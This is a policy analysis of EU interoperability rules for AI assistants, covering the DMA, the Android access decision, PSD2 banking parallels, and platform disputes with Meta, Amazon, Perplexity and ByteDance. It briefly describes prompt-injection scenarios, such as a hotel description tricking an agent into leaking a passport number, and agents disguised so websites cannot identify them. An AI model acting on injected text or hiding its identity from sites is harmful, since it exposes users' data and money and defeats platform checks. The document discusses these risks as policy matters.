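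Before deciding against extending Article 7 to social networks, the Commission hired a contractor to study the question. The study, finished in December 2025, included a technical review, interviews and a consumer survey in all 27 member states. The contractor judged both types of interoperability feasible, though the difficulty varied. Consumers were more interested in vertical interoperability, such as adding another company's content moderation to a network they already use, than in messaging people on a different network.

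The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gave two reasons for not extending the duty. First, the study had found more technical complexity than in messaging and limited demand for horizontal interoperability among both businesses and users. Second, the messaging rules had not applied for long enough to support a conclusion.

Both reasons count against an early horizontal mandate for agents. Survey answers about a service that people have never used are weak evidence of what they would do with it, and demand for agents could be quite different, since a person who wants a hotel room cares little which company's software finds it. The lack of a track record is a stronger objection to using Article 7 as a model for agents, because its own drafters say they cannot yet judge it.

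### What the 2023 security analysis got right

Writing before Meta had published its design, Blessing and Anderson thought secure interoperability was possible but would need many new protocols and procedures. They expected the hardest problems to be about trust between competitors. Their main concerns were identity, spam and encryption.

To send an encrypted message to the right person, the sender's app needs the recipient's public key, the code used to encrypt messages to her, and the sender needs to know that the account is hers. Messaging companies keep the directories of keys, so a dishonest or hacked company could substitute its own key and read the messages. Publicly auditable directories would expose the swap, but only after it had happened. When two companies are involved, each user also depends on the honesty of a company she didn't choose.

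Meta's signed tokens only partly solve this. They prove that Balsio vouches for an email address, but WhatsApp must trust Balsio to have checked it properly. Blessing and Anderson also worried that services would come under pressure to drop anonymous accounts. Threema, which did not interoperate, hasn't faced that pressure. People in mixed groups do give up some privacy, however. According to GeekRadar, every member can see the WhatsApp users' phone numbers and the Balsio users' email addresses, even if they have never been in contact.

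Spam is difficult to detect because encryption hides the content of messages from the company. WhatsApp, which was banning nearly 100 million accounts a year, relied mainly on user reports and on metadata, such as how many messages each user sends and to whom. Both are harder to use when messages pass between companies. If Alice reports Bob, who uses another service, her company has to pass the complaint to his, and the usual practice of attaching the previous five messages would share part of her conversation with a company she has no relationship with. Meta avoided some of these problems by keeping the outside apps connected to its own servers.

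Encryption works across the two services, but Meta says it can't make its usual promise about that encryption because it controls only one of the two apps. Whatever protocol the services use, Meta can't guarantee what the other company does with a message before encryption or after decryption.

The rollout has hardly tested Blessing and Anderson's analysis of spam and abuse. They cite a scenario in which a criminal sets up a fake messaging service, invents some users and requests access. They warn that gatekeepers would have less freedom to cut such a service off quickly. Two small partners went through Meta's onboarding, which is little evidence of how the system would cope with fifty partners, some of them dishonest.

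### How banks had to admit outsiders

Budgeting apps and payment companies often used to get into bank accounts by asking customers for their passwords and logging in as them. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015 and in effect since January 2018, gave them a legal way to get access. Customers who can use their accounts online may let other companies read their account information or start payments for them. The bank must cooperate even if it has no contract with those companies. This duty applies to small banks as well as large ones, whereas the DMA's applies only to large platforms.

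An outside company that starts payments must first obtain authorisation from a national financial supervisor, hold at least €50,000 in initial capital, and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. One that only reads accounts must register and carry insurance. Each then identifies itself to banks with a qualified certificate, a digital credential from a supervised issuer. The certificate contains the company's authorisation number, its permitted roles and the name of its supervisor, so a bank can automatically check whether a company it has never dealt with is allowed to do what it asks.

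The customer normally approves a payment with two independent proofs, such as her phone and her fingerprint. For a remote payment, her approval is valid only for a particular amount and payee, so nobody can reuse it to send the money elsewhere. Some payments are exempt, including some small ones. In the Lisbon booking, tying approval to the amount and payee would stop a malicious hotel description from diverting a payment the user had already approved, but the assistant could still ask her to approve the wrong hotel.

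A bank may block an outside company only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must also report the incident to its supervisor, which creates a record that someone outside the bank can examine. This reporting duty seems worth copying for agents, because a provider can nearly always cite prompt injection as a reason to refuse access.

### Who bears the loss

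If €600 leaves a customer's account through an outside payment company without her consent, her bank must refund her by the end of the next business day after she reports it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and tells the authorities. If the payment company was responsible, it must compensate the bank immediately. The payment company must also prove that its part of the transaction was properly authenticated and recorded and had no technical fault. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used her lost or stolen card or login, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

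She doesn't have to find out which company failed. The bank pays her, and the two companies work out afterwards which of them was at fault. This is possible partly because the licensing rules ensure that the other company has insurance.

The refund covers only unauthorised payments. If a fraudster persuades a customer to approve a transfer, the customer generally bears the loss under PSD2. This gap could matter a great deal for agents, because an assistant deceived by prompt injection may be using authority that its user gave it.

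### Uptake, fraud and the successor rules

Britain has the clearest figures on uptake. It adopted PSD2 while it was an EU member, and its competition authority also ordered the nine largest banks to build to a common standard. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standard, counted about one million users in January 2020, two years after launch, and more than 15 million by mid-2025. Compared with that growth, it is too early to call WhatsApp's third-party chats a failure because of their slow start.

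PSD2 did not prescribe a single technical interface. The Commission evaluated the directive in 2023 and found mixed success in opening up accounts. Outside companies were still complaining about unreliable bank interfaces and obstacles to access. Britain's common standard probably helped, although its banking market differs from the rest of Europe's in other ways.

The evidence on fraud is less useful because it doesn't show whether opening accounts to outside companies made fraud more or less common. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.3 billion in 2022, but that total includes payments that no outside company started. They also found lower fraud rates where customers had used the two proofs, especially for card payments, which supports strong authentication.

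The United States, where no mandate was in force, offers a rough comparison. Companies such as Plaid connected apps to bank accounts, at first with customers' passwords and increasingly through agreements with banks. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, demanded payment for access, and Plaid agreed to pay. The market produced interoperability, as Marro and Torr expect it to for agents, but a large bank could still charge for it.

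In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement to replace PSD2 with a directly applicable regulation and a third directive. The new rules will give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw the access they have granted, and will list obstacles that banks may not impose on outside providers. They also extend refunds to customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their payment provider. Online platforms that leave fraudulent content up after a warning may have to reimburse the payment providers. PSD2 still applies for now, because the new rules must first be adopted and a transition period will follow.

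### How far the comparisons hold for agents

A person who receives a scam in a chat may notice something odd and report it. When B's agent responds to a message with a booking or a payment, possibly nobody has read the message. User reports, which Blessing and Anderson regard as the most effective form of moderation at scale, would then arrive only after the damage. Metadata would also be less useful, since hundreds of requests a minute look suspicious from a person but may be normal for an agent comparing hotels.

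Banking is a better comparison than messaging here, because a request from outside has consequences there too. PSD2 handles the risk by admitting only licensed companies, verifying each one and deciding in advance who pays if something goes wrong. But a bank's computer receives narrow, structured instructions, such as to transfer €140 to a given account, while an agent may have to interpret free text. A certificate proves which company sent the text, but not that the company's agent is free from manipulation.

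Banking also differs in that the outsider acts on an account the customer already holds, and her bank's own login procedure confirms that she agrees. This resembles vertical access to a phone more than a request to B, which may never have heard of A's user. A licence also takes money and time to obtain. That is tolerable for a payment company, but requiring a licence for every agent that requests a room price could exclude the small providers a mandate is supposed to help. A lighter rule for price requests and a stricter one for payments would follow PSD2's distinction between reading an account and moving money.

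Refunds work for payments because the loss is a sum of money, but they cannot make a passport number private again after an agent leaks it.

These two cases show that a mandate can work technically and that details such as a default setting or a common standard can decide how many people benefit, but they are not enough to estimate what a mandate would do for agents. Neither can be cleanly compared with the same market without a mandate, and so few people use interoperable messaging that the absence of a large security failure is weak evidence that it is secure. The Commission plans its next review of the DMA for 2029, more than a year after WhatsApp's duty to connect calls takes effect.

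## The EU decision that opens Android to rival AI assistants

The EU's first interoperability mandate for AI assistants covers their access to phones. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission told Google which functions of its Android operating system it must open to competing AI services, and by when. The mandate is vertical, meaning it lets an assistant use the phone's functions but does not oblige one company's agent to work with another's.

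About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, according to the European Commission. On these phones, Google's assistant Gemini can start at a spoken command, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks inside other apps. Users can also install ChatGPT or Claude, but these run as ordinary apps without most of those abilities.

### How a specification decision works

The vertical duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA has bound Google since March 2024, but the article does not list the features that Google must share. The Commission can fill in these details through specification proceedings, which it must finish within six months. It opened case DMA.100220 on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and took comments until 13 May. It asked outside companies whether the measures would work, what was missing and whether the deadlines were realistic. Google could read every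 response, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). That access may have put off small developers that depend on Google's app store.

The July decision is legally binding but carries no fine. Specification proceedings do not assess whether a company has broken the law, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignores the measures, the Commission can open a separate investigation, which can lead to fines of up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

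In Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, Alba Ribera Martínez, who co-wrote the paper on mobile ecosystems cited earlier, contrasts the Google case with the Commission's 2025 decisions on Apple, which corrected the way Apple was already applying the law. The Commission acted before Google had disclosed how it would apply Article 6(7) to AI features, because it wanted to keep the market open before any company dominated it.

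### The 11 features

The features follow the steps of a task. The user starts the assistant (invocation), and the assistant works out what she is doing (context) and acts for her (actions), using computing power throughout (resources). Ribera Martínez argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) that a gap at any one step would make fair competition unrealistic.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Needs certification |
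|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on home button or navigation handle | Open on top of the current app and receive information about the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data on the device | Search data from many apps in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions without being asked | Yes |
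| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Use actions that other apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use Google's small AI models on the phone | No |
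| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

A phone's main processor would drain the battery if it listened for a wake word all day. Phones therefore use a digital signal processor, a low-power chip that runs a small model trained on a particular phrase and wakes the main processor when it detects a likely match. Google has kept this function of the chip for its own assistants. The decision will let other companies load their own sound models and will eventually let several assistants listen at the same time. The duty covers only phones that already have the necessary chip.

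A phone that can listen for several wake words makes multi-homing easier, because a user can ask one assistant about travel and another about work. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, adds that this would weaken Google's control over a single default, which was central to its dominance in search. Android also keeps data that apps choose to share in a searchable store called AppSearch, which only the phone's one default assistant can read. Under the decision, Google can no longer reserve that access for the default assistant. Unlike a horizontal mandate, which might weaken multi-homing, this vertical one should strengthen it.

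The Lisbon booking depends mostly on the two main ways an assistant can act inside apps. If B's travel app offers a "book a room" action and the user permits it, A's assistant can call that action directly. If the app offers no such action, A's assistant can use screen automation, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and taps through it while the user does something else. The Commission mentions the user's consent to screen automation but not B's consent.

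Screen automation could therefore give A's assistant some of what a horizontal mandate would, without any agreement between A and B. But the decision binds only Google. B has no duty to respond to A's assistant, offer it a booking action or accept the booking, and B could still try to block automated use of its app.

Google must provide all 11 features free of charge and make them as effective for rivals as for its own services. When it adds a function to one of them, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini. The duty extends to Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google cannot pass the engineering work on to those manufacturers. This may be difficult. In an earlier dispute over screens for choosing a browser or search engine, Google argued that it did not control how manufacturers introduced them, and Ribera Martínez notes that full implementation took a year longer than the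 law allowed.

The decision gives rival assistants the same tools as Gemini, but it doesn't give them the same placement on new phones. Manufacturers may still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for that position.

### What changed between the draft and the decision

The April draft listed proactive suggestions and access to Google's own apps as separate features. The Commission now describes proactive suggestions under context-aware intelligence, and access to apps such as Gmail, Calendar and Maps under structured integration. The larger changes are to timing and control.

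| | Draft, April 2026 | Decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most features | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Deadline for several wake words at once | During 2027 | 1 August 2028 |
| Access to the most sensitive features | Any app, with the user's consent | Certified services |
| Who may vet applicants | Neutral third parties | Google and independent certifiers |
| Public progress reports | All five types | Final report on each feature, others if the Commission asks |

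The press release says users will start to benefit in July 2027, but the binding deadline for most features is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest.

The Commission also dropped several references to application programming interfaces (APIs), the documented entry points through which one program uses another. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an API. The final measures require it only to give others "the ability to enrol a sound model". Ribera Martínez objects that outsiders can test an API against its documentation, whereas Google might now comply through a barely documented function. She expects the Commission to need more staff and more testing to find out whether rivals get what Gemini gets.

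Her concern is reasonable, although Google must still provide complete and well-documented APIs wherever they are relevant. The looser wording also helps avoid one of the objections to mandates in general, that a regulator that fixed an interface in 2026 might freeze a design engineers would want to replace by 2028. The cut in public reporting has no such benefit. If developers could read the monthly reports, they could warn the Commission about a problem before a deadline passed.

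### How certification will work

For the five sensitive features, Google may require an assistant to meet conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but it may not add commercial conditions. The measures use the term "Qualified AI assistant" for an assistant that meets the requirements. According to Ribera Martínez, such an assistant must reason well enough to act on a user's intent by itself and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing the assistant's resilience.

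These requirements are hard to measure. No current model seems to be immune to prompt injection, so a lot depends on how much resistance Google considers adequate. Google must publish draft terms for comment by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027, and must accept applications from that day. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks, so a company that applied on the first day and failed would hear by the end of May. It would then have about five weeks to fix the problem and reapply to get an answer by 1 August.

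Google may suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users. Ribera Martínez points out that the measures do not explain how strong this evidence must be. She compares the power to Play Protect, Google's tool for disabling harmful Android apps, which she says has a record of false positives. An assistant that cannot act for its users for several weeks may lose them permanently, even if Google later admits a mistake. But a platform that finds an assistant leaking passwords cannot wait for a regulator to finish an investigation. If Google had to report every suspension to the Commission, under a duty similar to the one banks have when they block an outside company, the Commission could check Google's evidence without delaying its response.

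### The case for opening Android early

Fiona Scott Morton, a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel and a co-author of *Equitable Interoperability*, makes the fullest case for the measures. She argues that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that cannot work properly on it is unlikely to reach them. Rivals can offer an ordinary app, but she doubts that users will choose one that cannot do the most useful things.

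Scott Morton compares Gemini's position with Google's earlier conduct in search. In 2024, an American court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of search revenue for default placement. Rivals lost the queries they needed to improve their products. European and American authorities have tried for more than a decade to curb Google's conduct in search and remedy the monopoly, with little success. She wants to prevent a similar monopoly in AI services rather than try to dismantle one later.

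The comparison is persuasive about the harm waiting could do, but less so about the likelihood of a monopoly. ChatGPT still had about two thirds of chatbot traffic in early 2026, even though it lacked Gemini's privileges on Android. However, an assistant needs little access to a phone to answer questions and much more to book a trip across several apps. Gemini's advantage would therefore matter more as people hand over more tasks to assistants, and past chatbot traffic may understate it.

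Scott Morton wrote before the final decision and assessed the Commission's draft measures. If the market could tip as quickly as she fears, the seven-month delay hurts competition. The new certification step does too, unless Google and the independent certifiers handle applications fairly.

Scott Morton also expects guaranteed access to phones to attract investment in European AI companies. This is plausible, but nobody can test it before the features exist. A gatekeeper may respond to the law by withholding a product. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would delay its new Siri AI in the EU because of the DMA. Scott Morton does not expect Apple to keep some 500 million Europeans waiting for long, especially if Android phones start to offer a wider choice of assistants.

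### Whether consent protects users

Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system, but the April draft kept this exception narrow. Google could not restrict access based on an app's purpose, and any protective measure had to apply equally to Google's own services and be independently verifiable.

Apple (2026) argued in its consultation response that the draft had in effect reduced the exception to a consent screen. It said a simple game could ask for continuous microphone access, and Google would have no effective way to intervene once the user tapped "Allow". Apple cited a survey of 205 people who decided which data AI agents could use. About 90% granted more access than the task needed, and 78.2% accepted an agent's false statement that it required certain data. A user's consent also does little to protect other people. If she lets an assistant read her messages, it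 can read what her friends wrote to her without their consent.

Apple has an interest in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone, but its evidence on consent is still relevant. The Commission appears to have accepted part of Apple's argument, since the final measures add certification and suspension.

Google remains dissatisfied. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) describes two loopholes from the perspective of Android's security team. One is that any app may request ambient data without certification, including live input from the microphone, camera and screen. The other is that Google must let users bypass certification and grant even screen automation to an uncertified app. A scammer who persuades someone to install a fake assistant could then talk them through the bypass as well.

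The complaint about ambient data is strong. An assistant needs certification to change the display's brightness, but not to receive a continuous feed from the microphone. The Commission may have reasoned that ordinary Android apps can already request microphone access. It also requires the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google, so Kleidermacher and Liderman's word "hidden" does not fit the access it describes. Even so, continuous listening seems at least as sensitive as some of the functions on the restricted list.

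The bypass is harder to judge. It weakens protection against scams, but it also limits Google's power, because a user could still choose an assistant that Google had refused. Much will depend on how easy the bypass is to find. Few people may find an option deep in the settings, as WhatsApp's third-party chats showed. A prominent option would be more useful to both honest developers and scammers.

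Twelve security specialists co-signed Google's post and asked the Commission to consult people in their field. Several work for testing or certification companies, which could gain business from stricter rules, though this doesn't make their concerns wrong. Google adds in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that phone makers already vet the assistants they give deep access to. This vetting protects users, but it also means that a new assistant needs a manufacturer's approval before it can compete on equal terms.

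Apple proposes a different design, in which a rival assistant would send its most sensitive requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system. In the Lisbon booking, A's assistant could ask that agent whether the user was free on 12 May and would receive only "yes" or "no", instead of the whole calendar. The operating system's agent could also ask the user to confirm a payment. This would limit the damage from a compromised assistant.

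This design would also make every competitor depend on how well the gatekeeper's agent understood and carried out requests. If Gemini or Siri could read the calendar directly while A's assistant had to ask the gatekeeper's agent, A would still be at a disadvantage. The design would be fairer if the gatekeeper's own assistant had to use the same route. The risk of prompt injection would remain, because the trusted agent would still have to interpret requests from an assistant that might already be compromised.

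### The conflict with the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components, including operating systems. Manufacturers must limit a product's attack surface, protect the integrity of data and process only the data the product needs. These duties reflect the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

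*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a briefing for the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, argues that this law and the DMA cannot both apply to the same deep functions. If Google opens the microphone and screen to many companies, it enlarges the attack surface. If it limits access to what is strictly necessary, it may fail to give rivals equally effective access. The briefing, published before the draft measures, proposes tiered access, with certification for deep functions. The final decision adopts something similar for five features.

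Equal access does conflict with least privilege, but less than the briefing suggests. Least privilege limits a program's access to what its task requires, whichever company made it. If Gemini needs the calendar to book a trip, A's assistant needs it for the same reason. The principle therefore allows equal access for an assistant that does the same job, though not for a torch app, which has no such need.

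Each additional company with deep access adds risk, even if its assistant has only the permissions it needs. Ten assistants give attackers ten codebases and ten teams to target. Certification can exclude the least secure assistants, but it cannot reduce the risk to what it was when Google controlled every program with such access. The Commission has to weigh that extra risk against the benefits of competition.

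The Commission has said publicly that the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's data protection law continue to apply, that Google remains responsible for proportionate safeguards, and that users choose which assistants to trust. This is correct, but it gives Google little guidance when one law favours opening a function and another favours closing it. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*, 2026), but nobody could justify that much confidence a year before the features were due.

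Supporters of the decision regard Google and Apple's security campaign mainly as lobbying. Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* argues that the measures threaten both companies' business models. That gives them a reason to exaggerate the security risks, but prompt injection is a problem regardless of their motives.

### Google as the certifier of its rivals

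Ribera Martínez makes the opposite objection, arguing that the Commission has given Google too much control and contradicted its own March 2025 decision on how Apple must open the iPhone to connected devices. In that decision, she says, the Commission found that lawmakers had considered cyber security and data protection as grounds for limiting access but had accepted only integrity. It also ruled that a gatekeeper may not decide which companies benefit, and that distrust of outsiders is no justification because nobody can verify it independently.

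Google may now judge whether a competitor's assistant is secure and its developer reputable. The five restricted features include every action in the table and two of the three sources of context, so a rival cannot match Gemini's most useful functions until it qualifies. A rival can also qualify through an independent certifier, but Google approves the certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals.

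Kleidermacher and Liderman give a nearly opposite account of the same system. They complain that outside certifiers could admit an app without any oversight by Google, and they want Google to keep the final say on approval, suspension and revocation. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Google might choose the certifiers without reviewing each of their decisions, but they conflict on revocation. Ribera Martínez's account is more convincing on that point because she cites the paragraph that gives Google the power to revoke.

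She suggests that the Commission may have changed its approach because AI agents carry different risks from connected devices. This seems right. Headphones may have security flaws, but an AI agent can also be tricked by a sentence in a hotel description into sending someone's passport number to a stranger. The Commission therefore had good reason to allow stricter checks for assistants than for headphones.

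The Commission had less reason to give so much of the checking to Google. The April draft would have required neutral examiners and the same test for Google's own services. If Gemini had to pass the same certification, Google would have an incentive to keep the conditions reasonable, and a refusal would be easier to challenge. The terms due in February 2027 will be the first real evidence of how Google intends to use its discretion.

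### Google's appeal

Google confirmed on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed against the Android decision and a separate order to share search data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. The case is before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google argues the orders harm privacy safeguards and create new security risks. Google also says that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

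An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, and the court appears not to have ordered one by early December 2026. Google must therefore keep preparing for the February deadline. The judges may have to decide how far the word "integrity" covers security, which would affect Apple and any other company that later comes under Article 6(7).

### Whom the DMA could reach next

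Apple and Microsoft already have the same duty for their operating systems, although the Android measures do not bind them. Apple's new Siri is likely to be the next dispute, because it will use a version of Google's Gemini model. Scott Morton argues that Apple must make any function it gives Siri available to rival assistants, whichever company built the model, because Apple controls the iPhone's functions.

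OpenAI, by contrast, can request access to Android's features without having to open its own assistant to anybody. Năsulea and Năsulea criticise this asymmetry because the DMA does not cover some of the most widely used AI services. The Commission could address the gap by designating those services as virtual assistants, a DMA category it has not yet used. Even Google's Gemini and Google Assistant are not designated, though its search engine, maps and browser are. CERRE considers the virtual assistant category suitable for agents, and the Commission plans to assess whether to designate AI services.

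The category fits A's general assistant better than B's travel agent, which sells rooms and may give access only to B's own service. The DMA could therefore cover large assistants but leave out many of the specialised agents they would need to work with.

Lawmakers could add a new category for generative AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also opposes this as premature, because a list based on today's chatbots might discourage their developers from trying other designs. This argument is stronger against a new category than against the existing one, which defines an assistant by what it does, regardless of the technology behind it.

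Suppose the Commission designated A's assistant, and A also sold hotel rooms through a booking service that appeared inside it. B could ask for the same function on equal terms. The DMA's ban on favouring one's own products in rankings would also apply to the assistant's recommendations, and it addresses steering more directly than interoperability does. B could still refuse A's requests.

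## How platforms have treated outside agents without a mandate

Several large platforms have refused agents they do not control. Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store, and the developers of 151 apps in China told ByteDance not to let its phone assistant operate them. Over the same period, Etsy, Walmart, Visa and others made agreements with agent providers. No interoperability mandate required these companies to admit an agent, so their choices are the best available evidence of how platforms treat outside agents without one.

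### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline might use it to send boarding passes, and some AI companies used it to offer a general assistant that people could message like any other contact. On 15 October 2025, Meta banned those assistants. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026), the ban applied to companies whose main service was AI, so the airline could still answer its customers with a chatbot. Meta AI became the only general assistant on WhatsApp.

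GDN Online reported that the developer of the Poke.com assistant complained to the Commission, as did the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under EU antitrust law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. That same month, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy while the authority investigated.

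The Commission sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. Meta readmitted the assistants on 4 March, but for a fee. In April, the Commission sent further objections and said it intended to order Meta to restore access. Meta offered one free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before the ban, including free access, within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta must keep those terms until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission considered the fee equivalent in practice to the ban. It published little about the amount, but a fee for each reply could have that effect. If a provider paid five cents per reply, a user who received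 20 replies a day would cost it €30 a month, for a service that many people use for free.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It argued that OpenAI and other very large firms could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That objection is fair as applied to OpenAI, but the complaints against Meta had come from much smaller companies, which would have found the fee hardest to pay.

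The Commission has so far found only that Meta "at first sight" broke the law. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive to them. It also notes that an EU court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health in 2001, and that the Commission then withdrew the order. But the Commission may not need to prove that WhatsApp is indispensable. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court dropped that requirement for platforms that a company had developed for others to use, and the Commission describes the WhatsApp interface as such a platform.

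The Commission published the full decision in October 2026. No outcome of Meta's appeal seems to be public, and the order remains in place.

This dispute concerns vertical access, because the assistants' developers wanted to reach people through WhatsApp rather than exchange messages with Meta AI. The DMA's messaging duty did not help them, because it connects services that people use to message each other. The Commission therefore had to use ordinary antitrust law, and almost eight months passed between the ban and the order. That was quick for an antitrust case, but a start-up that reached its users only through WhatsApp could have failed in that time. Antitrust law also applies only to dominant companies, so it offers no remedy when a small travel site blocks an assistant.

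### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to buy something, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Before the launch, Amazon had told the start-up's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store.

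The two companies disagreed most about identification. A browser sends each website a short label called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active agent. Amazon could have used such a label to block the agent. A developer who expects a site to block an agent therefore has a reason to disguise it as a human user, which makes it harder for the site to check the agent for real dangers.

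Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026, a judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. It barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

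Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith explained that the hacking law punishes a person or company that intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The user's browser fetches Amazon's pages, while Perplexity's servers receive only screenshots from her computer. The court therefore concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, with the Assistant as her tool. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users accomplices to a federal crime.

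The ruling is narrow. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and whether a company with more control over its agent might be "accessing" a website itself. The second question could matter a great deal for agents that run a browser on the provider's servers. The ruling also doesn't prevent Amazon from restricting agents through its terms of service. In the Lisbon booking, B probably couldn't accuse A of hacking if A's assistant worked through the user's browser, but B could ban agents in its contract with her.

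Amazon has since turned to contracts. On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could affect the outcome because the August ruling applies only to the facts then before the court.

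### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Meta declined, although the two companies are business partners. Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed the complaint. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms the users had accepted.

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had not commented on the block, but when it launched Muse it wrote that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that these go into secure storage. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's system may keep passwords where the language model can't read them. That would protect against some kinds of prompt injection, but Meta would still hold the passwords.

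An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app and argued that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon has not always followed this principle. Its Buy for Me feature, which it began testing in 2025, orders goods from other retailers' websites. In January 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon let them opt out.

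TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. If so, the policy is unlikely to be a response to a flaw in any one agent.

### Chinese apps and the Doubao phone assistant

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built its Doubao assistant into the system software of phones made by its partner Nubia. The assistant can carry out a task across several apps by simulating taps on the screen, much as screen automation will work on Android in the EU. ByteDance introduced it on a prototype phone, the M153, in December 2025. The consumer version followed in September 2026, but its ability to operate the phone was still in beta, according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026).

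In December, owners of the prototype reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payment app, closed unexpectedly when the assistant ran it. A representative of Tencent, which owns WeChat, said the company had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might have been responsible. On 24 September 2026, owners of the new NaviX Ultra phone found that Tencent's game Honor of Kings forcibly logged them out. ByteDance's team said the assistant had not operated Tencent's game systems, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

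ByteDance responded by letting app developers decide. It held a 30-day consultation on rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which let a developer allow or refuse automation for an entire app, a page or a specific action. The assistant will stay out of apps whose developers have explicitly refused. By mid-October, there were 151 such apps on the two Nubia phones, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026).

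| Company | Apps that refused | AI app of its own on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 65 | Yuanbao |
| Alibaba | 23 | Qwen |
| Kuaishou | 14 | Kling AI |
| Meituan | 11 | None named |
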